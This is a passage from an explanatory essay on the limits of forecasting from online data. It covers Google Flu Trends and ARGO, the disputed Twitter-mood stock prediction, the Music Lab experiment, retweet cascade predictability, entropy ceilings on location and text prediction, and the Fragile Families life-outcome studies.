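The failure of 2009 probably involved both. Overfitting had let in search terms that followed winter illnesses, and nobody noticed this until a pandemic changed when people caught flu and what they searched for.

### Forecasts that did better

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Flu Trends with predicting the same share of flu-related doctor visits as last week, a rule that needs no search data or fitting. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, and that of Flu Trends was 0.38. Part of the rule's advantage came from using official figures that the CDC had since revised. With the figures as first published, where these were available, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The rule also can't be applied until Friday, when the CDC reports on the previous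 week, but a hospital would still have done better with it than with Google's estimate. Using last year's number instead would have given an average error of 0.73 points, because flu seasons differ so much.

Search data can still improve on this rule if the forecaster combines them with official figures. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) built a model, ARGO, that uses the CDC's past figures, including those from half a year and a year earlier, and up to 100 search terms. Every week it refits to the previous two years of data and drops the terms that add nothing, which leaves about 14 on average. If people stop using a term when they are ill, the term soon loses its weight in the model.

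The table gives each method's root mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, divided by that of the "same as last week" forecast. A number below 1 means the method had a smaller error than that forecast.

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 | 0.70 |
| Last three official figures | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
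| Flu Trends and last three official figures | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

ARGO's error was 39% lower than the baseline's over the whole period, while adding Flu Trends to recent official figures reduced the error by only 9%. ARGO also used a longer official history than the other methods, so not all of its gain came from searches. Yang and colleagues calculated the estimates afterwards, but for each week they used only official figures from earlier weeks. Flu Trends seems to have done well in the 2009 pandemic, but its numbers for that period probably come from the version Google fitted to the pandemic's first months.

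ARGO underestimated the first week of the pandemic outbreak, but corrected the error a week later by giving more weight to searches. Its timing of the 2012–13 peak was off by one week, compared with about four for Flu Trends. Yang and colleagues warn that a sudden change to the search engine would also affect ARGO, although they expect it to recover quickly.

By its last season, after another update in 2014, Flu Trends had an error 30% lower than the baseline's. Google discontinued it in 2015 and offered the raw search data to selected research teams.

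### Twitter mood and the stock market

Chance matches are an even greater risk in finance, where a stock index has only one history and a researcher can compare it with any number of things. Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010), in *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, collected 9.9 million tweets from February to December 2008 and kept those in which people described how they felt, with phrases such as "I feel". They used the words in these tweets to calculate seven daily measures of public mood. One was the balance of positive and negative words, and the other six included Calm, Kind and Happy.

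They first tested whether past mood helped to explain daily changes in the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies, beyond what past changes in the index already explained:

today's change = a + b₁ × yesterday's change + … + c₁ × yesterday's mood + … + error

If mood adds nothing, all the c's are zero. Bollen and colleagues tested this for seven moods and for histories of one to seven days, making 49 tests. Calm was significant at the 5% level for histories of two to five days, and no other mood was significant for any history. With 49 tests, we would expect two or three significant results by chance. The four significant results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because histories of three and four days, for example, contain mostly the same data.

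Bollen and colleagues then trained a neural network on data up to 28 November and had it predict whether the index would rise or fall on each trading day from 1 to 19 December. The network that used prices and Calm was right on 13 of 15 days, or 86.7%. (The abstract gives 87.6%, which is impossible over 15 days.) They calculated that coin tosses would be unlikely to do as well, but the same network without any tweets was right on 11 days, so the claim that Twitter helps rests on a difference of two days. A network that is right 11 times out of 15 in the long run would get at least 13 right in about one such test in five. Of the seven combinations of prices and mood that they tried, two did better than prices alone, two did equally well and three did worse.

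The paper received wide press coverage, and its authors joined a hedge fund, Derwent Capital Markets, to trade on the idea. Lachanski and Pav (2017) report in *Shy of the Character Limit* that the fund raised tens of millions of dollars and shut down within a year. Its assets sold at auction for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million. Funds close for many reasons, so the closure is only weak evidence against the method.

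The replication is stronger evidence because it used tweets from the same months of 2008 as the original study. Trading signals often fade once they are published, so a test on later years could not have shown whether the original effect was real. Lachanski and Pav bought about 90% of the original tweets from Twitter; users had deleted the rest. They applied standard text-analysis software and found no effect of mood. Bollen and colleagues had discarded tweets from 2007 and early 2008 without giving a reason. Lachanski and Pav added these and again found no significant relation between mood and the index. They could not repeat the original analysis exactly because the software that measured Calm was proprietary, and they report that the original team gave no meaningful response to their questions. They suspect that the software had fitted noise in the data, and that the researchers were likely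 to find a measure that seemed to work because they had so many to choose from.

Posts by investors may contain more information than the mood of the general public. Lachana and Schröder found that the sentiment of market articles on Seeking Alpha, an investment website, was related to short-term stock returns, but the effect on prices did not last. LeCompte's *Distilling Social Media to Trade the Stock Market* describes a March 2025 paper in which Anthony Cookson and colleagues built daily indexes of sentiment and attention from millions of posts on StockTwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha. They removed whatever the news and earlier posts explained, and tested a trading strategy on what was left. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return fluctuates, was 1.2. This is more believable than the result of Bollen and colleagues,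 whose accuracy would imply a ratio above 3, according to Lachanski and Pav. However, a ratio of 1.2 shows skill only if it exceeds what an investor would have had by holding the market over the same years.

### Forecasting film sales

In 2010, Sitaram Asur and Bernardo Huberman reported that the rate at which people tweeted about a film before its release predicted its box-office takings better than a market in which people bet on films. Bollen and colleagues called the study "ground-breaking" and took encouragement from it. Lachanski and Pav write that a study by Wong and colleagues discredited Asur and Huberman's work in 2012, but they do not explain how.

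Even if the number of tweets about a film does correlate with its ticket sales, tweets may add little to what a forecaster already knows. A studio that expects a hit books more cinemas and buys more advertising, which increases both tweets and ticket sales. Forecasters can check whether tweets help by comparing a forecast based on the number of cinemas, budgets and similar facts with the same forecast after adding tweets.

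In 2010, Sharad Goel and colleagues made this kind of comparison for web searches about films, video games, songs and flu. Searches predicted sales well on their own. They often added little to a good baseline, though the gain was sometimes large. For flu, searches were only slightly better than a simple model based on past official figures. Searches are therefore likely to be most useful where there is no good baseline, such as for a product with no sales history or a town without prompt official flu figures.

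### When the platform shapes the data

Google's suggested searches changed what people typed, and social media platforms affect behaviour even more directly because they choose what each user sees. Researchers can mistake patterns produced by a system's design for human behaviour, a problem *Bit by Bit* calls "algorithmic confounding". *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen when a platform ranks posts by likes, shares and comments. Posts that attract reactions become more visible and so attract more reactions. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and does not estimate its size.

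A change in how a platform ranks posts can mislead a forecaster. Suppose 2% of the people who see posts about a new film share them. If the platform shows the posts to 10,000 people, the forecaster counts 200 shares. If engineers then change the ranking and 20,000 similar people see the posts, the count rises to 400, although interest in the film hasn't changed. Dividing shares by views would solve the problem, but Di Marco and colleagues point out that researchers who study sharing usually don't know who saw what. The most direct way to measure the effect of a ranking change is to show different rankings to randomly chosen users, which normally only the company or its partners can do.

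Forecasters can detect drift by repeating an old measurement and checking whether the result has changed. This has become harder since Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. Zhao and colleagues warn that when platforms close or change access, researchers may be unable to draw the same kind of sample or retrieve the same variables. Lachanski and Pav were still able to buy the tweets they needed. Public data can also be unstable. Yang and colleagues downloaded the Google Trends history of the same search terms on 25 days in April 2015 and got different numbers, which made ARGO's estimates vary.

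The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to obtain non-public data from very large platforms and search engines. Users in the EU also have a legal right to download their own files, which they can donate to researchers. But Zhao and colleagues note that these files differ between platforms and change over time, so a researcher who repeats a study a few years later may find that a field has disappeared or has a new meaning. The people who donate also vary by platform. In one study, TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram.

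## Social influence and the difficulty of predicting what becomes popular

Even with complete data from a platform that never changed, a forecaster would struggle to predict which song, film or post would become popular. An item's popularity tends to lead more people to choose it, so a small early lead can grow into a large one. This effect is called cumulative advantage.

### Cumulative advantage in an urn

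This works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each draw is like a customer choosing between two songs, where the chance of picking each song equals its share of past sales.

Suppose the player draws red, red and blue. The probabilities are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. The order blue, red, red has probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4, which also multiply to 1/12. Every order with the same number of reds is equally likely, and multiplying by the number of possible orders gives

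probability of k reds in n draws = n!/(k!(n − k)!) × k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1)

After three draws, the player is equally likely to have drawn zero, one, two or three reds. After 99 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 99 has a probability of 1%.

The share of red balls eventually settles, because one extra ball hardly changes the share in an urn that holds thousands. But at the start, it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. A second player who starts with an identical urn will almost certainly end up with a different share. Someone who saw only a final urn with 85% red balls might look for a reason why red is better, although there is none.

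Before the first draw, the best forecast of the long-run share of red balls is 50% in every game, which gives an R² of 0 over many games. After n draws, the best forecast is the current share, and its R² is n/(n + 2), which is 0.83 after 10 draws and 0.98 after 100.

A head start improves a colour's odds but doesn't guarantee it a majority. If the urn starts with two red balls and one blue, red ends up with the majority in three games out of four. The extra red ball could represent the advantage of being a better song.

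### Eight histories of the same market

A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether its hits would become hits again. In *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem by running the same small music market several times. Their 14,341 participants visited a website called Music Lab, where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

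Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Each world started with no downloads and developed separately. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random positions. The second time, the website ranked them by downloads, which made the choices of earlier visitors more influential.

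Visible download counts increased inequality, making popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular than they were among people who chose independently. They also made success less predictable, since the same song did well in some worlds and badly in others. Both effects were stronger when the website ranked the songs. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its success among independent listeners. The best songs rarely flopped and the worst rarely became hits, but any other result was possible. Watts later cited "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

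This experiment is unusually strong evidence of a limit to prediction. A forecaster who knew everything about the songs, but nothing about who would visit which world and when, would have to make the same forecast for all eight worlds. The differences between the worlds are therefore irreducible error for that forecaster. The size of the effect may be different elsewhere, because the songs were new to everyone and there was no advertising, radio or advice from friends.

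*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity so that unpopular songs seemed to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so quality still had some effect.

### Skill and luck on Twitter

In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tested how predictable cascades are outside an experiment by trying to predict how many times tweets would be retweeted. They made only ex-ante predictions, meaning predictions made before a cascade starts, because later ones may come too late to act on. For example, a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings, but the film can no longer be improved by then.

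They divide success into skill and luck. Skill here means any lasting quality of a post or its author, including how well the post suits its audience, and has nothing to do with the skill of a forecaster. If S is success and Q is quality, the share of the variation that is due to luck is

F = E[Var(S|Q)] ÷ Var(S) = 1 − R²

Var(S|Q) measures how much success varies among posts of equal quality, and E averages this over all levels of quality. If the variance of success is 100 across all posts and averages 60 among posts of equal quality, F is 0.6, and the best possible forecast based on quality alone would reach an R² of 0.4. In the urn with one ball of each colour, F is 1.

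Nobody can observe quality directly, so Martin and colleagues approximated it with everything they could measure. They used tweets from February 2015, which Hofman and colleagues later reanalysed to compare ways of scoring a prediction. After removing spam and keeping only links to 100 popular English-language websites, Martin and colleagues had 852 million tweets from about 51 million users. Fewer than 3% of the cascades reached 10 retweets. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the fourth.

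Information about the content predicted almost nothing. The website, subject, topic and time of posting gave an R² close to 0, and adding the past success of the same link left it well below 0.05. Basic user information, such as follower count, gave nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets of the user's last 200 posts raised R² to 0.42, and it reached 0.48 on the 183 million tweets with complete user and content information. The user's past success alone predicted nearly as well as all the information combined.

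The previous best result for predictions made in advance, by Eytan Bakshy and colleagues in 2011, was an R² of about 0.34. Their model was still very well calibrated, because its predicted sizes closely matched the actual ones on average, with an R² of about 0.98. A publisher could therefore use such a model to estimate the total reach of a thousand posts much more reliably than the reach of any one of them.

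### A simulation with perfect information

A model of real data may predict poorly because it lacks information, so Martin and colleagues also simulated cascades in which they knew everything except how chance events would turn out. They built a network of 7 million users, a few of whom had very large followings. Whenever someone shared a post, each neighbour who had not yet shared it did so with a fixed probability. The cascade ended after a round with no new sharers. They defined a post's quality as its reproduction number R₀, the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces.

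They simulated 1,000 cascades for every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of quality, 8 billion in all. They could then calculate how much cascade sizes varied when the user and the quality were the same.

When all posts had the same quality and R₀ took values that reproduce the average cascade size on Twitter, a forecaster with perfect knowledge achieved an R² of about 0.93. Most of the variation came from the starting users, whom the forecaster knew. When R₀ averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% from post to post, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact quality of every post.

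It may seem odd that known differences in quality make prediction harder. The likely reason, according to Martin and colleagues, is that posts with a higher R₀ produce cascades that are larger and also much more variable. A textbook model of spreading shows the same pattern. If each sharer leads to a random number of new ones, following a Poisson distribution with average R₀, then

average size = 1/(1 − R₀)  and  standard deviation = √(R₀/(1 − R₀)³)

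As R₀ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the average cascade grows from 1.25 sharers to 5, and the standard deviation grows from 0.6 to 10. A forecaster who knows that a post is highly contagious can therefore expect a larger cascade, but the range of possible sizes is still wide.

In another simulation, the forecaster had only a rough estimate of quality. At an R₀ of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the estimate rose from 20% to 30%. This result is hard to interpret because, according to Martin and colleagues, all posts in the simulation had the same quality, and a forecaster who knew that could ignore the estimates without losing accuracy.

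### Watching how a cascade starts

Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) were more optimistic in *Can Cascades be Predicted?* They studied 150,572 public photos that were uploaded to Facebook in June 2013 and reshared at least five times. They used each photo's first five reshares to predict whether it would reach ten.

They chose this task because cascade sizes on Facebook roughly follow a power law. About k/x of the cascades that reach size k also reach a larger size x. About half will therefore double in size, so random guessing will be right half the time.

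Cheng and colleagues were right 79.5% of the time when they used all the available information. Using only measures of speed, such as the time between reshares, they were right 78.0% of the time. Accuracy was 73.0% with only information about the people who reshared the photo, 63.7% with only information about the original poster, and 55.8% with only the content of the photo and its caption. Accuracy rose slightly when the researchers waited for more reshares and again predicted whether the number would double. It was above 80% for photos posted by the pages of celebrities, companies and other organisations, and just under 70% for those posted by individuals.

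Different people often upload the same photo, which also gave Cheng and colleagues something close to a natural version of Music Lab. They identified 983 groups of identical photos, containing 38,073 cascades. Within a group, one or a few uploads typically received most of the reshares. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all cascades are equally large and approaches 1 if one has all the reshares, was 0.79. However, the best model correctly predicted about half the time which of ten uploads of the same photo would spread furthest, compared with 10% for random guessing.

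The groups are a less clean test of luck than the experiment, because the people who uploaded the photos had different numbers of followers and the cascades could affect one another. For photos with at least ten uploads, the largest cascade was twice as likely to come from the first fifth of the uploads as from the last fifth, perhaps because many people had already seen the photo before the later copies appeared.

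### Why both results hold

The results from Twitter and Facebook are compatible because Cheng and colleagues used the first five reshares in their forecasts. In the urn model, observing the first five draws raises the R² of the best forecast from 0 to 0.71, even though the colours are equally good. Early reshares may reflect a photo's quality, but they also make it more popular by showing it to more people. This is why Martin and colleagues argue that "peeking" at early popularity improves forecasts because of cumulative advantage.

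The targets were also very different. A photo that stops at 12 reshares and one that reaches 12,000 have both at least doubled from five. To grow from 5 reshares to 5,120, a cascade has to double ten times, and under the power law only about one in 1,000 does. A model that predicts the next doubling well may therefore be poor at predicting the final size. Missing the few huge cascades greatly lowers an R² based on final sizes.

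Content was a weak predictor in both studies, though it does have some effect. In slides on their study, Martin and colleagues list a 2014 experiment by Tan, Lee and Pang, whose model used the wording of two tweets to predict which would do better and was right 65.6% of the time. That is useful to someone choosing between two drafts, but it is only about 16 points better than chance.

### Extreme successes are easier to rank

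Miotto and Altmann (2014) reported in *Predictability of Extreme Events in Social Media* that the greatest successes are the easiest to predict. They studied 16.2 million YouTube videos, 4.6 million questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, 0.8 million threads in Usenet discussion groups and 72,246 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. They predicted whether each item would pass a threshold, such as 1,000 views within 20 days, rather than the number of views.

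Miotto and Altmann first sorted the items into groups by what was known about them, such as a video's category. The best possible strategy for this task is to predict success for the groups with the highest success rates. They scored this strategy with 2 × AUC − 1, which rescales the ranking score AUC so that 0 is no better than chance and 100% is a perfect ranking.

About 6% of videos passed 1,000 views. Predictions of which ones would scored 3% using the day of the week, 31% using the category, and 90% using the number of views after three days. As with Twitter and Facebook, measuring early popularity helped far more than anything known in advance. Even so, 120 videos that each had 50 views after two days had very different view counts two months later.

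In all four datasets, the score rose with the threshold. Suppose the chance of exceeding x views is 1/x in one category and 1/x^1.2 in another. A video in the first category is then about 4 times as likely as one in the second to pass 1,000 views and about 16 times as likely to pass a million, so the category is more informative at the higher threshold.

Still, a video in the better category has only a one-in-a-million chance of a million views. A forecaster who predicted a hit for every such video would be wrong almost every time. The score measures the ranking and does not account for how rare hits are. Miotto and Altmann's result is useful to a platform that wants to watch the most promising 1% of videos, but it does not mean that anyone can predict the next big hit.

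### How much of the remaining variation is luck

Martin and colleagues found that accuracy hardly improved further once they knew a user's past success. They inferred that much of the remaining variation comes from randomness in how posts spread, but acknowledged that new information or better models might still help. But their formula defines F, the share of variation due to luck, as 1 − R² for a perfect model, and no real model can do better than that. An R² of 0.48 therefore suggests that luck accounts for at most about 52% of the variation, and the true share could be much smaller.

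A plateau shows that the information added last helped little, but there may be better information that nobody has collected. Martin and colleagues worked out a tweet's topic from the title of the linked page. They did not measure whether the article was funny or the picture striking. They knew how many followers a user had, but not which followers were online or what else was competing for their attention. Events outside the platform matter too, and *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026) tries to capture some of them by giving a model data on public attention.

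The choice of model seems to be a smaller problem. Martin and colleagues settled on random forests, which average many decision trees. Linear regression and single decision trees did somewhat worse, but the overall pattern was the same. The choice of score matters more, because R² is sensitive to outliers. A few enormous cascades can lower it a great deal even if the model ranks ordinary posts well.

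Some of the explained variation, which the formula counts as skill, may also be luck from an earlier period. A user may have many followers because an early post happened to spread. That user's later posts will do well, and past success will predict this in a model. In the urn, too, past draws predict later ones very well, although neither colour is better.

The simulation cannot show how much luck there is in the real world, because randomness is one of its assumptions. Each simulated user decides at random, with a fixed probability, whether to share a post. A real person may share it because she happened to open the app on the train, and someone who knew that could have predicted it. The simulation does show that if such individual decisions are unpredictable, the size of a cascade is too, even when everything else is known.

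The simulated network was also simpler than a real one: it never changed, and it left out the clusters of friends and the limited attention that affect how posts spread. Martin and colleagues expect more realistic models to give different numbers but the same general conclusion, so 0.93 and 0.60 should not be taken as ceilings for Twitter.

Researchers have used entropy, a measure of how irregular a sequence is, to estimate the limit on how accurately individuals' movements can be predicted. The most convincing evidence of a limit for cascades comes from the Music Lab experiment, in which the same songs had different levels of success in separate groups of listeners. This evidence applies to forecasts based on the product alone, and someone who also knows the audience might make better ones.

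### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models can use a post's full text and images, so researchers can test whether crude measures of content limited the accuracy of earlier models. In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026) predicted the final size of discussions, meaning the original post plus all replies, on the social network Bluesky and in three Reddit communities. Their best model, MMG-PopNet, combined text, images, timing, the author's follower count and the structure of the replies. The table gives its R² for discussion size using only the original post, and using replies from a short and a long observation window.

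| Community | Original post only | Short look | Long look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.21 | 0.32 (2 minutes) | 0.55 (20 minutes) |
| Reddit, question-and-answer sessions | 0.12 | 0.33 (15 minutes) | 0.62 (60 minutes) |
| Reddit, video games | 0.13 | 0.37 (20 minutes) | 0.69 (90 minutes) |
| Reddit, the future | 0.14 | 0.36 (30 minutes) | 0.75 (180 minutes) |

Some of the improvement from left to right is automatic, because the final size includes the replies that the model has already seen. On Bluesky, 23% of replies and original posts had appeared by 20 minutes. The researchers also dropped discussions that had already ended, so the later columns cover fewer discussions. But most of the improvement probably comes from information about how fast a discussion is growing. When Sahu and colleagues removed the timing of replies from the model, the average error for size rose by 18.7% in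 the two Reddit communities where they tested this.

The first column is not comparable with the 0.48 from 2016, although it looks worse. Sahu and colleagues predicted replies rather than retweets, and they scored the logarithm of the size, which gives huge cascades less weight. They also did not give the model the author's past success, which had provided most of the predictive power on Twitter. Their results suggest that even a much closer analysis of the content is a poor substitute for that information.

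Large language models have not changed this so far. On Bluesky, the models that Sahu and colleagues tested predicted every measure of popularity less accurately than MMG-PopNet, even after training on the task. *Forecasting the Buzz* (2025) reports that language models were poor at predicting a hashtag's popularity as a number, but that their reasoning about the topic and its likely audience improved the predictions of a separate, smaller model. Newer language models may do better at both.

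Many published accuracy figures for cascade prediction are also too high. Researchers often divide cascades at random into a training set and a test set, so a model can learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods on citations of physics papers, first with a random split and then with a split by date. Errors were 38% to 151% higher with the split by date, and a different method performed best.

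Not all of that increase is due to leaked information, because the task also changed. The random split gave the model data on each paper from its publication, while the split by date gave it data on all papers over the same calendar period, whatever their age. Splitting by date still makes sense because the people in the data change quickly. Only about 16% of the Twitter users who were active in either of two neighbouring two-day periods were active in both. Martin and colleagues split their tweets by date, so their 0.48 does not have this problem.

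All the methods that Peng and colleagues compared rely on peeking, as do most recent models of cascades. None of these newer studies shows that ex-ante accuracy has improved since 2016, and none repeats the 2016 test with a modern model. Repeating it would now be difficult for anyone outside Twitter, which no longer gives researchers free access to its data.

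## How predictable individual people are

Researchers have tried to predict where phone users will go, what Twitter users will write, and who will have a child or do well at school. They can often say where someone will be in an hour's time, but for most events several years away they do little better than guessing the average, even though people have habits and leave long records of them.

### How entropy sets a ceiling

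Entropy measures how uncertain the next item in a sequence is. If the possible items have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Take someone who spends 80% of her hours at home and 20% at work, in random order. Her entropy is

0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits

The best forecast is "home" every time, which is right 80% of the time.

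Researchers use this reasoning backwards. They estimate a person's entropy S from the record and ask how accurate a forecast could possibly be. Suppose there are N places, and the best guess is right with probability Π. The entropy is then highest if the other N − 1 places share the remaining probability equally, which gives

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

If a person has N possible places to be and their location has entropy S, nobody can predict it more accurately than the Π that solves S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1). Here H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) is the entropy of an event with probability Π. This limit is called the Fano bound, after Fano's inequality in information theory. With two places, log₂(N − 1) is 0, so an entropy of 0.72 bits limits accuracy to about 80%.

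The bound becomes less exact as the number of places grows. Suppose a researcher includes eight other places that the woman no longer visits, so that N is 10. Her entropy is still 0.72 bits and the best possible accuracy is still 80%, but the ceiling rises to 91%. A researcher who believed 91% was achievable would keep looking for a better model when none can exist.

The order of visits also matters. Someone who switches between home and work every hour spends half the time in each, so the frequencies alone give an entropy of 1 bit and a ceiling of 50%, but a forecaster who notices the pattern will always be right. Researchers therefore estimate the uncertainty about the next place given all the earlier ones. A common method is to find, at each point in the record, the length of the shortest stretch starting there that has not appeared before. The estimated entropy is log₂ of the record's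 length, divided by the average length of these stretches, so a person who repeats long routines has a low entropy. The estimate is reliable only for long records and stable habits, and can go wrong if the person moves house or changes jobs.

### Where a phone user will be next

In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues applied this method to the phone records of 45,000 people. They found that the maximum possible accuracy for predicting a user's next location was about 93%, as Xu and colleagues report. For people who were typically more than ten kilometres from the centre of their movements, this limit hardly depended on how far they travelled.

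The 93% was an upper limit on accuracy, not the accuracy of any actual forecast. The task was also rather easy, since always guessing a person's usual location is right about 70% of the time in the phone data that Hofman and colleagues cite. But simple forecasts can come close to such limits. In a study of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire that Xu and colleagues describe, guessing each person's most frequent location was right about 80% of the time. A model that also used the person's current location was right more than 90% of the time, and adding earlier locations improved it only slightly.

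A location in Song's data was the area around a phone mast, and the records were hourly. Both choices affect the ceiling on predictability. If a man changes location four times a day, each time in a different hour, the forecast "same place as an hour ago" will be right in 20 of 24 hours, or 83% of the time. With predictions every five minutes, "same place as five minutes ago" will be right about 99% of the time. The man's behaviour is the same in both cases, and neither forecast ever predicts that he will move.

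Researchers found the same effect with detailed GPS data. The ceiling fell as the interval between observations grew from 5 to 90 minutes. It rose from about 90% to 93% when they enlarged the areas from roughly 0.15 to 3 square kilometres, since a larger area is easier to guess. Another team reduced N by counting only the places people could reach in one step from where they were. This lowered the ceiling in every setting they tried, by more than 30% in the most extreme one.

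A high ceiling for location therefore mostly reflects how much people stay put and return to the same places. It is less useful for predicting departures from routine. A forecaster who chooses among the places in a person's record can never predict a first visit to a new place, and Xu and colleagues cite evidence that people who explore more are harder to predict.

### Predicting what someone will write

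The entropy method also works for text, with words instead of places. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) applied it to the posts of 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each user mentioned most often. Given everything a user had already written, the next word typically had an entropy of about 6.6 bits, the same as a choice between 97 equally likely words. Users' vocabularies averaged about 5,000 words, and the Fano bound gave an average ceiling of about 53% on the accuracy of predicting the next word.

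The true limit could be much lower than 53%. That ceiling assumes the best case for the forecaster, in which one word has a probability of 53% and thousands of others share the rest equally, and real language does not follow this pattern. If the next word were instead one of 97 equally likely words, the entropy would still be 6.6 bits, but the best guess would be right only about 1% of the time.

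Bagrow and colleagues then estimated how accurately an ideal method could predict a user's words from other people's posts. The posts of eight or nine contacts gave the same maximum accuracy as the user's own earlier posts. For an unlimited number of contacts, the researchers estimated a maximum of 60.8% without the user's own posts and 64.0% with them. The paper became known for the claim that friends' posts provide 95% of the achievable predictive accuracy, which is the ratio of these two numbers. Bagrow and colleagues warned that a platform might be able to profile people who had deleted their accounts or never joined.

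But with randomly chosen users in place of the contacts, the ceiling was still 51.2%. Most of the 60.8% therefore comes from the general structure of English and what everyone was talking about, and the connection between friends adds only about ten percentage points. The 95% is also a ratio of two ceilings, and the accuracies a real model could reach might have a very different ratio.

In *Limits to Predicting Online Speech Using Large Language Models*, Remeli, Hardt and Williamson (2024) collected 6.25 million posts from 5,102 users, their contacts and random people, and measured how well four language models predicted 250 posts by each user. The models made predictions either without seeing any other posts or after seeing earlier posts by the user, by the user's 15 most-mentioned contacts, or by random people. For all four models, the user's own posts helped most, followed by the contacts'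 posts and then those of strangers. A small model trained on a mixture of the user's and the contacts' posts did not do significantly better than one trained on the user's posts alone.

This is good evidence that a friend's post is less informative about a person than one of the person's own, but the test differed slightly from the original. Remeli and colleagues used 250 posts from each source, whereas Bagrow and colleagues had about 2,200 posts per person on average, so 15 contacts would have supplied about 33,000. A very large collection of friends' posts might still make up for a missing account.

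Remeli and colleagues measured uncertainty in bits per character. Without other posts to learn from, the models' uncertainty about a user's posts was between 1.5 and 2 bits per character, compared with an estimated 1.12 bits for ordinary English. Only the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, got down to about 1.12 bits, and only when it had the user's earlier posts. Some of the improvement came from learning whom the user tended to mention and which hashtags they liked. At 1.12 bits per character, a 100-character post has 112 bits of uncertainty, so a typical post of that length has a probability of about 1 in 5 × 10³³ of appearing word for word.

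Predicting exact words is a strict test, because a model gets no credit for predicting the right opinion in different words. Remeli and colleagues cite other studies in which models inferred a user's location, relationship status or political leaning from posts. An advertiser or a government may care more about this information than about the wording of the next post. The four models also date from 2019 to 2024, and current models are much stronger. The researchers wanted to include GPT-3 and GPT-4 but could not, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities they needed.

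### Predicting children's lives

In the late 1990s, researchers began to follow thousands of children born in large American cities, including a disproportionate number whose parents were unmarried. They surveyed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Matthew Salganik, who had run the Music Lab experiment, and his colleagues used this survey for a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. Hundreds of researchers received the data up to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, perseverance and whether a parent had lost a job.

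The competitors could use any method, and the organisers scored all of them on the same families, using outcomes the organisers had kept secret. None of the six outcomes was very predictable. The best R² for school grades, for example, was 0.19. The best models were only modestly better than a linear regression with four variables picked by an expert.

Six outcomes may not be typical of a whole life. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from eating breakfast to household income, in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026). For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, chose the one that predicted best for some of the families and tested it on others. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model was no better than guessing the average for everyone.

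Skill was measured as the chosen model's R² minus the R² of a very simple baseline, a regression that used only the most useful fact. The median skill was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06. For 31% of all outcomes, the baseline did better than the model chosen from thousands. With so few families, a model can look best by luck during selection.

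The most predictable outcomes were things that change slowly or follow from earlier measurements:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Whether the parent looking after the child was married to the other parent | 0.63 |
| Height | 0.62 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |

As with flu, machine learning seemed successful at predicting height only because the baseline left out an obvious earlier measurement. The best model's R² was 0.29 higher than that of the baseline, which used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height relative to others at age 9, the simple model's R² also reached 0.62.

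Outcomes about only the parents had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for outcomes about only the child. Scores that combined several answers were easier to predict (0.06) than other outcomes (0.02), probably because chance variation in the separate answers partly cancels out. For the same reason, a city's crime total is easier to predict than one person's arrest.

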